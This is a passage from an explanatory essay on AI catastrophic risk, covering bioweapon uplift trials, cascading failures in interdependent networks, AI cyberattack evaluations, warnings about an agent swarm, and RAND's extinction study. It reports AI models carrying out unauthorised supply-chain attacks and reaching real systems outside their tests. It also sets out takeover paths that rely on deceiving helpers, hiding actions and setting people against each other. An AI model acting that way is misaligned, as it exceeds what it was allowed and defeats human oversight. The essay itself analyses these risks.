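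On this view, the difficulty of acquiring the necessary skill and organisation has protected the world more than any lack of information. But the Soviet Union eventually produced biological weapons on an industrial scale, so a determined state can overcome these difficulties. A skilled individual may not need an organisation. The FBI concluded that a single army scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, although a scientific panel later said the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it.

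### How far does AI lower the barrier?

AI has already done much to remove the shortage of information, but it is harder to tell whether a chatbot can replace an experienced colleague. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the research group SecureBio and others published in April 2025, covers practical laboratory problems, including some whose answers are hard to find in print. Expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent.

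AI companies began to treat the risk as real soon afterwards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. In a small trial by Anthropic, people who used the model wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those written with only the internet. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

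Two trials published in February 2026 found different effects of AI on how well novices did in biology. In one, novices answered biology questions on a computer, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. In the other, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting harmless tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. People with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

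The laboratory trial supports the idea that written advice does not easily make up for a lack of practical skill. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. It also used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. The participants were beginners, whereas AI might be more useful to someone who already has laboratory training and lacks only a few specialised skills.

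AI may also change what is possible for experts. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses cannot infect people, and the researchers had left viruses that infect humans out of the models' training data. Designing a virus that spreads among people would be much harder, and it would be difficult to test a design without infecting anyone.

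These studies all concern people who use AI. A hostile AI would already have the knowledge, but it would need people or robots to do the physical work. It might have less difficulty with some of the organisational problems that held back Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet Union, because it would not have to keep information secret between parts of a project. The companies' safeguards are mainly meant to stop malicious users and would offer less protection against a system that had escaped its developer's control.

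### COVID-19 as a test of response

COVID-19 tested the world's response to a new disease, whatever its origin. An expert group set up by the WHO favours an animal origin, and Wertheim's study found no sign that the virus had adapted to growing in a laboratory. The study's method can detect long cultivation, but it could miss the escape of a virus recently collected from nature. Dhawan and colleagues note that investigators cannot exclude a laboratory accident because they never received all the information they requested.

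Scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. No one had developed a vaccine for a new disease so quickly. Researchers designed one of the successful vaccines within days of seeing the genome, and most of the remaining time went on testing and production. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

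The Covid-19 emergency continued after vaccines became available. WHO researchers estimated that there were 14.8 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, in 2020 and 2021. About 70 per cent were in the second year, after the first vaccines existed. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and by the start of 2022 only about a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose. The New York Times puts the pandemic's total toll at more than 25 million deaths.

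During the COVID-19 pandemic, electricity, water and payment systems kept working almost everywhere, and most shops had food. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and recovered the next year. But many countries ran short of tests and protective equipment in the first months, hospitals postponed operations, and school closures affected more than a billion children.

The same services might not survive a much deadlier disease. COVID-19 killed about 1% or less of the people it infected, and most of the dead were old, so most drivers, nurses and power station workers accepted the risk of going to work. If the disease had killed a third of the working-age people who caught it, many workers would have stayed at home, and the services would have failed for lack of staff. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "wildfire" scenario of this kind, in which one or more pandemics disrupt food, water, power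 and law enforcement. But governments would probably have acted faster against such a disease, and more people would have followed the rules, so it is hard to say how much worse the outcome would have been.

### Places that shut themselves off

A few places escaped the 1918 influenza by keeping people out. The governor of American Samoa heard of the epidemic over the radio and imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of influenza. In neighbouring Western Samoa, the New Zealand authorities let an infected ship dock, and about a fifth of the population died. The town of Gunnison, Colorado, barricaded its roads and quarantined rail passengers, and got through the worst months with hardly any cases. Australia's sea quarantine only delayed the virus until early 1919, when it seems to have been less deadly.

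Isolation again protected islands during the COVID-19 pandemic. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had few or no excess deaths over the next two years. Tonga had no outbreak until February 2022, when the virus arrived during relief work after a volcanic eruption, and by then most adults had received a vaccine. In both countries, isolation delayed widespread infection until vaccines developed abroad were available. The islands also continued to receive goods by sea. A community that cut itself off during a worldwide collapse would have neither foreign vaccines nor imported goods, and it would still need a warning early enough to close its borders.

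### A hazard noticed before it existed

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove, but all known life uses the same form of each basic building block. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the reversed forms. Immune systems and natural predators often recognise bacteria by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises the fear that such bacteria could spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

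The scientists thought that making a mirror cell was at least a decade away, and they called on researchers not to try. Kate Adamala, the first author, had been working towards one and stopped. Scientists and policymakers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Researchers still disagree about which work to restrict. Individual mirror molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and some scientists fear that broad restrictions would block harmless work.

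Scientists rarely identify a danger this early or give up their own research because of it. But the restraint so far is largely voluntary, and it works only while the research remains too difficult for anyone who chooses to continue. AI that speeds up biological research could make the work easier and the ten-year estimate too long.

### No pandemic has had an opponent behind it

No pandemic has ended a civilisation by itself, and in that respect the historical record is reassuring. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people, many of them young adults, at the end of a world war, but governments and economies carried on.

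The epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas are the most troubling exception. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that they killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, and a Spanish army and its local allies captured the city the following year. The Spanish took advantage of the epidemic, though they had not designed the disease and hardly understood it. The parallel with today is loose, because the victims had no immunity or vaccines and faced one epidemic after another for generations. Still, the case suggests that a disease is far more dangerous to a society that also has an enemy.

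Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill, while an opponent could choose one for the harm it does and try again after a failure. It might still fail, as Aum Shinrikyo did with a naturally deadly pathogen. Nor could anyone direct a virus once it was spreading, because it would keep evolving in the people it infected. It is harder still to know whether any pathogen could kill everyone.

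An opponent could more easily interfere with the response. In Sverdlovsk, officials who controlled the records maintained a false explanation of the outbreak for 13 years. The disease there did not spread from person to person. With a contagious disease, a much shorter deception could be enough to disrupt the response. If cases doubled every three days, false laboratory reports that delayed the response by two weeks would leave officials with about 25 times as many patients to find.

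## How easily could the systems behind the world economy fail together?

The services that kept running through COVID-19 depend heavily on one another. Power stations need communications to coordinate with the rest of the grid, phone masts and data centres need electricity, and banks, fuel suppliers and supermarkets need both. If one service breaks down, the failure can spread to those that depend on it and then to others, which engineers call a cascading failure. Software helps run all of these services, so a hostile AI might be able to start a cascading failure even without missiles or a laboratory.

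### How a cascade spreads

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents a simple model of two networks that depend on each other.

One network might consist of power stations and the other of the computers that control them. Random links join the stations to one another, and a different set of random links joins the computers. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer gets its electricity from the same station. A station or computer works only while it belongs to the main cluster of its network, the one large group whose members can all reach each other. A failure then spreads in steps:

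1. Some power stations fail, and the computers that they supplied stop.
2. The gaps cut other, undamaged stations off from the main cluster. These stations stop, and so do their computers.
3. The computers have a different pattern of links, so the new gaps cut off a further set of computers, and the stations that relied on them stop too.
4. The failures pass back and forth until a stable cluster remains in both networks or nothing works at all.

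The mathematics is fairly short. Suppose that each station has *k* links on average, that a share *p* of the stations survives the initial failure, and that a share *w* is still working when the cascade ends. A station is useless if none of its neighbours works, and the chance of that is e^(−*kw*). For one network alone, the equations then come down to

*w* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kw*))

If two networks depend on each other completely, a station needs a working neighbour and so does its computer, so the bracket appears twice:

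*w* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kw*))²

With an average of four links, the two equations give these results:

| Stations lost at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually as it loses stations and falls apart once about 75 per cent are gone. Two networks that depend on each other collapse abruptly at a loss of about 39 per cent, when the working share of each drops from 31 per cent to zero. After small losses the dependence makes hardly any difference, so operators could run such a system for years without noticing how fragile it was.

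A collapse can also appear to be levelling off while it is still under way. When 40 per cent of the stations fail, the share still working falls to 53, 43 and then 39 per cent in the first three steps. For the next nine steps it falls by less than three percentage points at a time. Then it drops from 22 per cent to 18, 11 and finally zero.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, nodes with very many links, can become a weakness. Hubs help a single network withstand random failures because they hold it together. But in a pair of networks, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails.

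### Partial dependence

Real systems rarely depend on each other completely. Some power stations can run without outside instructions, and many data centres have their own generators. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) changed the model to allow for this and found that weaker dependence makes the collapse gradual instead of abrupt, although failures still pass back and forth.

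In one of their cases, every computer needs a power station, but only some stations need a computer. If more than about 21 per cent of the stations need one, the computers still fail abruptly, while below that level they decline gradually. At 21 per cent, with four links per node, the computer network finally fails when about 54 per cent of the stations are lost, with a fifth of the stations still working. Giving more stations a way to run by hand would therefore protect both networks.

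This reassurance may not extend to networks that follow geography. Power lines and cables mostly join nearby places, rather like neighbouring squares on a grid. In *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012), any dependence between two such grids made their collapse abrupt. When the grids depended on each other completely, losing about 17 per cent of each was enough to cause collapse, while a single grid could lose about 41 per cent.

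These percentages are not forecasts for real countries, because the models leave out batteries, repair crews and substitutes. The models also treat anything outside the main cluster as failed, although a town cut off from the national grid can sometimes get electricity from a local power station. They still give a good reason to doubt that a long record of small failures shows a system is safe, because a system can absorb many small failures and then collapse after a slightly larger one.

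### A faulty update

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers, many of which could not restart properly without help. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet the failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies and government offices around the world, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at about $5.4 billion.

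CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand, one at a time. About 97 per cent were working again six days later. Delta Air Lines took about five days to restore its schedule and cancelled around 7,000 flights, while its main rivals recovered sooner. Staff at some airports wrote boarding passes by hand.

Most of these machines failed together because they ran the same software, not because the failure spread from one to another. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The model starts by removing nodes at random, but CrowdStrike's customers were not a random sample of computer owners. Large organisations buy that kind of security software, and many other people depend on them, so the share of computers lost was a poor guide to the harm. Computers with other operating systems kept running, as did electricity and telephones, and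 repairs would have been much slower without them.

### Spain and Portugal without power

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds. European grid experts traced the blackout to rising voltage. Generators disconnected to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage higher and made more generators disconnect. Automatic equipment then cut the lines to France, so the blackout hardly spread beyond the two countries. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack.

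The loss of power quickly stopped trains, and rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers in Spain. Card payments failed in many shops, and mobile service worsened during the afternoon as the batteries at phone masts ran down. Hospitals switched to generators. Engineers restarted the grid with hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, and Spain drew electricity from France and Morocco. Most Portuguese customers had power again by midnight, and nearly all Spanish customers did by early the next morning.

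Spain had enough electricity on the day of the blackout, but the government reported that too few power plants were available to hold the voltage steady, and that some of those on duty did not do it properly. The grid operator and the power companies blamed each other. Spare capacity helps only if it is the kind that runs short, and a country may not learn which kind that is until the power fails.

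The blackout was abrupt, as in the model, but the recovery was much better than the model allows. Very little equipment had broken, and the neighbouring grids were working. A blackout across the whole continent would have left no neighbouring grid to help restore power.

### A bad week in November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026 several large organisations suffered technical failures one after another. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, set out what happened:

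| Date | Organisation | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and workplace tools failed worldwide, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network fault stopped departures across the United States for over four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug delayed payments |
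| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage delayed departures |
| 17 November | Apple and Marriott | An internal update interrupted Apple's services, and a technical problem affected sign-ins at Marriott |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages went down during maintenance |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that an attack had caused them. A cluster like this can occur by chance. If 300 large organisations each had one newsworthy failure a year, there would be about six in an average week. Reporters also look harder for more failures after the first few.

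The NSA's outage may still be indirectly connected to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up after staff installed urgent security fixes. The fixes were for flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a widely used programming language. Defenders can therefore cause outages while trying to prevent an attack, and the risk grows when many organisations rush to install the same fix.

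These failures were mostly short, and each stayed largely within one organisation or industry. That is mildly encouraging, but it does not show how well these organisations would have coped if all the failures had happened within the same hour.

### Nine months without the Strait of Hormuz

The largest disruption of 2026 was to shipping. About a fifth of the world's oil used to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. The United States and Israel began strikes on Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded with threats to ships that effectively closed the strait, as Ulrichsen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Adapting to Uncertainty in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

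Estimates of the disruption vary with how it is measured. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) cites satellite tracking by the International Monetary Fund that recorded 0.6 tankers a day in the week to 11 October, 99 per cent below normal. But many tankers were sailing with their tracking signals off. The data company Kpler estimated that crude exports through the strait were only about 40 per cent below their pre-war level in early October, and they had been higher the week before. Another company, Vortexa, estimated that September oil flows from the Gulf, excluding Iran's, had reached 81 per cent of their pre-war level.

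Traders and navies had improvised ways to get oil out of the Gulf. Warships escorted some tankers, and other tankers shuttled oil to larger ships outside. This was dangerous and expensive. The International Maritime Organization recorded nine attacks on tankers in one week, the most since the war began, and the cost of hiring a very large tanker to Asia reached a record of nearly $1.4 million a day.

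Oil stocks had given these arrangements more time, but the stocks were running down. By May, Brooks and Harris were already estimating when the shrinking reserves would drive up prices (*The timing of the impending crude crisis*, 2026). Substitute routes proved vulnerable too. In July the Houthis, the Iran-backed group that controls much of Yemen, declared a blockade of Saudi Arabia in the Red Sea (Al-Monitor, *As Houthis declare Red Sea blockade on Saudi Arabia, oil markets brace*, 2026). In September a pipeline that had softened the shock shut down (Tai, *A critical pipeline that helped cushion the Hormuz shock just shut*, 2026). The International Energy Agency thinks that making the Strait of Hormuz less important would cost $40 billion, and that new pipelines would face the same threats (Rogelberg, *Making the Strait of Hormuz less relevant would cost $40 billion*, 2026).

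Hormuz is the only one of these cases in which an opponent kept up the pressure for months. Although the opponent closed one of the most concentrated points in world trade, a large part of the oil still got out. But people had telephones, satellites, banks and working ports with which to organise the alternatives, and an attacker would try to disable those services in a large cyberattack.

### Deliberate attacks on computers

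An attacker can target the supplier with the most customers and strike again during the repairs. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive software, known as NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. The shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers and reinstalled about 45,000 of them in ten days, while staff handled cargo by hand. A vital copy of its network records survived because a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline.

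NotPetya needed skilled people to plan it. By late 2026 AI systems could do much of that kind of work without help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

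Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

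The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, so an ordinary user could not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours and disconnect it. However, many companies have weaker networks than Zero Energy and nobody watching them at night.

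Results were more mixed in a test on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models had to find unknown flaws in software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

An AI system that can carry out attacks won't necessarily do so, but several have attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. In other simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks corrupt software that other organisations use. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test during security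 tests over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed.

### More flaws found, and more attacks

AI also helps defenders find software flaws. In October 2026 researchers who had examined PHP with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws in the language, which an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could install the fixes. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites.

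Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Defenders moved faster than attackers, although the rush caused outages for some. It also helped that researchers found the flaws first and reported them. A hostile AI that found such a flaw could keep it secret until it was ready to use it.

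The wider trend is less clear. In early November British officials said that companies were finding and fixing flaws at a much higher rate, with more than a thousand fixes in one month for Linux, the software that runs most servers. They had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. None of the weaknesses involved was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, AI seems mainly to have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which increases the risk to organisations that have been slow to fix known weaknesses.

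Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. The November outages suggest one reason for defenders' caution. An attacker can fail many times, but an automated defender that makes one bad change may shut down the company it is protecting.

### Could a swarm of AI agents take over the internet?

The most dramatic warning came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in an essay published on 12 September 2026. He worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of AI agents, a large group of AI programs that work together, might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a large number of computers that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. His main example of a swarm was the group of OpenAI agents that had broken into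 the AI company Hugging Face that July. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei also suggested that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Many security experts were sceptical. In Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify calls a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet is made up of many different networks and technologies. She also asks what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel calls the idea far-fetched and complains that people who predict it do not explain how the swarm would get from concept to reality.

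The objection about variety is strong if taking over the internet means controlling most of the computers on it. A flaw in Windows does not give an attacker access to a Linux server, and an attack on one model of router usually fails on another. CrowdStrike's update did not crash any Macs. An AI that can find new flaws quickly could attack different systems one after another, but it would have to keep succeeding while the owners of millions of networks noticed and responded.

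Variety offers less protection against disruption. Rahul Madduluri of the company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The CrowdStrike failure supports his claim, since a fault at one supplier disrupted services worldwide even though more than 99 per cent of Windows computers kept working.

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, makes a different objection. An ordinary botnet costs its owner very little to run, but AI agents need expensive computing power. They also need a model, and companies that sell access to models can watch for suspicious activity and cut it off. Attackers who use openly available models avoid that control but still have to pay for computing.

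The cost may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. At AISI's median of $168 per break-in, a million break-ins would cost $168 million, and about 92,000 copies of the model running at once could complete them in a week. This is a rough illustration, because real networks differ from Zero Energy and the figures exclude the cost of keeping control afterwards. A large state could afford this, but a criminal gang would struggle to. An AI might avoid the cost by stealing money or computing power, though thefts on that scale would give investigators something to look for.

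The ability to cut off access is a better safeguard, but it may not last. AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If it stayed at 4 to 7 months, open models would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, within Amodei's period. AISI cautions that it cannot predict from this comparison whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

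Other critics dispute the example behind the warning. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the security of OpenAI's test environment had been extremely lax and that the agents had done what their training rewarded. His account is a good reason not to describe the agents as rebels, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because lax security is common and a swarm can do damage without rebelling.

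The evidence supports part of Amodei's warning. AI agents can break into fairly well-protected networks cheaply, and some have attacked real organisations without permission. A more damaging attack than NotPetya is quite plausible. The estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is at least 20 times NotPetya's cost, well beyond any attack on record. The only evidence for control of the entire internet by September 2027 is an extrapolation from rapid progress. Nobody has shown how a swarm would keep control of so many different systems while their owners tried to remove it.

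### How an outage could become a collapse

Even a very destructive attack on the internet would not necessarily bring down civilisation, and none of the failures described here came close. Spain and Portugal recovered in less than a day, most of CrowdStrike's customers recovered within a week or so, and oil traders found ways to keep trading through a war.

In each case, though, people relied on something that still worked. Spain had its neighbours' electricity, CrowdStrike's customers had telephones and a known fix, and oil traders had banks and satellites. An attack that disabled electricity, communications and payments together would remove much of this help. Engineers need communications to restart a grid, and communications networks need power within hours. Hospitals and water companies can run on generators only while someone delivers fuel, and suppliers may not deliver it without payment.

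Causing such a combined failure is much harder than breaking into many office computers. Power stations and waterworks often run their machinery on separate, sometimes very old equipment that an intruder in the office network may not be able to reach. Different countries also use different equipment. But these barriers are weakening as companies connect machinery to the internet. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

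How long the disruption lasted would depend largely on whether the attack damaged physical equipment. Technicians can reinstall software in days or weeks if they have clean copies, as Maersk did. Large electrical transformers often take more than a year to replace, and manufacturers could not supply many countries at once. A hostile AI that could only crash computers would probably cause a severe but temporary crisis. An AI would have to destroy equipment in many countries, or keep breaking systems as fast as people repaired them, to cause a collapse.

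## Could an AI kill everyone?

A worldwide collapse would probably kill a very large number of people through hunger and disease, but it would not by itself cause extinction. Some communities grow their own food and use little electricity, and people elsewhere would adapt to whatever remained, so an AI that could black out a continent might still be unable to kill everyone.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

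In May 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer explained their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove it.

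RAND's researchers counted only complete extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. This kept the study focused on what the gravest warnings predict, but a scenario that didn't count as an extinction threat could still kill billions. The researchers also set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and examined only whether it could succeed.

The team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

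The main constraint is the weapons' limited effect. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer argues that even if all of them exploded, people would be too scattered for the blasts to reach everyone, and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and some small mammals survived that mass extinction without stored food, tools or an understanding of what was happening.

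Disease came closer to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99 per cent of people. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the number of survivors would be

8,200,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 820,000

No known disease that spreads easily between people is nearly that deadly. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave the same number alive if one person in 10,000 never caught it.

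If the survivors happened to be resistant to the disease, a town of 10,000 would have one on average and a city of a million would have 100, who might never find each other. If they had survived by isolating themselves, whole communities would remain, with their families, tools and skills. A population of 820,000 in working communities would have a much better chance of rebuilding than the same number of scattered individuals.

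RAND researchers thought that an engineered disease might kill nearly everyone it reached. They saw the main obstacle to extinction as communities that would isolate themselves once they learned of the danger, because the AI would have to find those people and kill them another way. They could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and they could not rule it out.

Their most alarming finding was about the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, at least near the poles. But they concluded that someone could make the whole planet too hot for people to survive by deliberately producing and releasing enough of certain gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. They called this a true extinction threat and said it might disprove their hypothesis. It would require a huge industrial effort hidden from international monitoring, and it was unclear to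 them what AI would contribute.

The popular summary of the study, that AI would find it very hard to kill everyone, is fair but limited. Three people examined three threats and found no conclusive scenario, which does not show that none exists. They also examined the threats mostly one at a time, while acknowledging that a capable opponent would probably combine them. No single threat would then have to reach everyone, and a much smaller population would be more exposed to whatever came next.

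### Four requirements

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that the attempt would fail if any of them were missing:

1. It would need the aim of causing extinction.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to hide its actions for long enough.
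4. It would need to keep operating without people, because it would have to continue after society had begun to collapse.

If the team is right, extinction by this path is no more likely than the least likely item on the list. In 2026 that is probably the ability to operate without people, since people still run the power stations and repair the data centres that AI depends on. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone will eventually create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers have already observed scheming and deception in their systems.

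Secrecy may matter less than the list suggests. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Paul Christiano described how an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If a government tried to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether the AI was the problem or the government was abusing its power. People might then fail to act against the danger even though it wasn't hidden.

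Human allies would be less useful to an AI trying to kill everyone than to one trying to take over, though. A politician or company might help an AI gain power in return for a share of it, but nobody with ordinary motives would help it kill everyone. The AI would therefore have to deceive its helpers about its purpose until it no longer needed them.

### If control came first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that works on threats to humanity, replied that RAND had tested the wrong event, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and led the Netherlands to surrender. On this view, an AI would first take control and could then cause extinction by any means and at any pace.

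An AI that kept searching for isolated survivors could eventually kill them all, even if a single, much more effective attack would probably leave some alive. Suppose 1,000 communities are in hiding and an AI gets one chance to find and destroy each of them. Even with a 99 per cent chance of success each time, about 10 communities would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be about 0.004 per cent. Now suppose the AI has only a 1 per cent chance of finding and destroying each community in any given year, but can keep searching indefinitely. About 366 communities would remain after 100 years and about 7 after 500. After 1,000 years, there would be a 96 per cent chance that none remained. These numbers are invented and ignore any new communities that the survivors founded.

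The Dutch example is weaker than the argument it illustrates. German troops had already been fighting in the country for four days, and the surrender put them in charge. An AI that could threaten cities but had no soldiers, police or robots would have trouble enforcing a surrender. The German occupation also ended five years later, when countries that Germany had not conquered defeated it. To avoid the same outcome, an AI would have to control every country that might intervene.

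The Observatory is right, however, that RAND's requirement of secrecy would disappear after a successful takeover, because it assumes that people can still fight back. The disagreement is then about how an AI could gain lasting control and whether it would then have any reason to kill people. An AI with secure control and no such reason might leave people alive but disempowered.

### Death as a side effect

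RAND researchers concluded that extinction was implausible unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it. Some researchers disagree that intent is necessary. People have unintentionally wiped out many species by clearing forests for farmland, and an AI pursuing industrial growth might destroy people's habitat in the same way. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano said in Toronto in November 2026 that he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if they could not keep the environment habitable.

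Waste heat gives a rough idea of how this could happen. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the sun. If energy use grew a thousandfold, the waste heat would equal about a sixth of the absorbed sunlight and would warm the planet by roughly 10°C, not counting the extra water vapour and other changes that would add to the warming. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated that warming of 11 to 12°C would make most of the places where people now live too hot to survive at times.

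A thousandfold increase would take about 350 years at 2 per cent growth a year, which is close to the recent rate, but 26 years at 30 per cent. About five more years of 30 per cent growth would raise the warming to roughly 35°C. No economy has ever kept up such growth, but factories that built more factories without human workers might.

The calculation assumes that the energy comes from sources such as nuclear fusion. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. An AI might also move its industry into space, or spare people because this would take few of its resources. Those who hold the side-effect view answer that an AI that gave no weight to human life would have a reason not to give up even those few. Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would give human life any weight. The side-effect argument does show that RAND's first requirement is too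 strict. A sufficiently powerful AI could cause extinction without aiming to, if its aim led to extinction and nobody could stop it.

### Methods nobody can foresee

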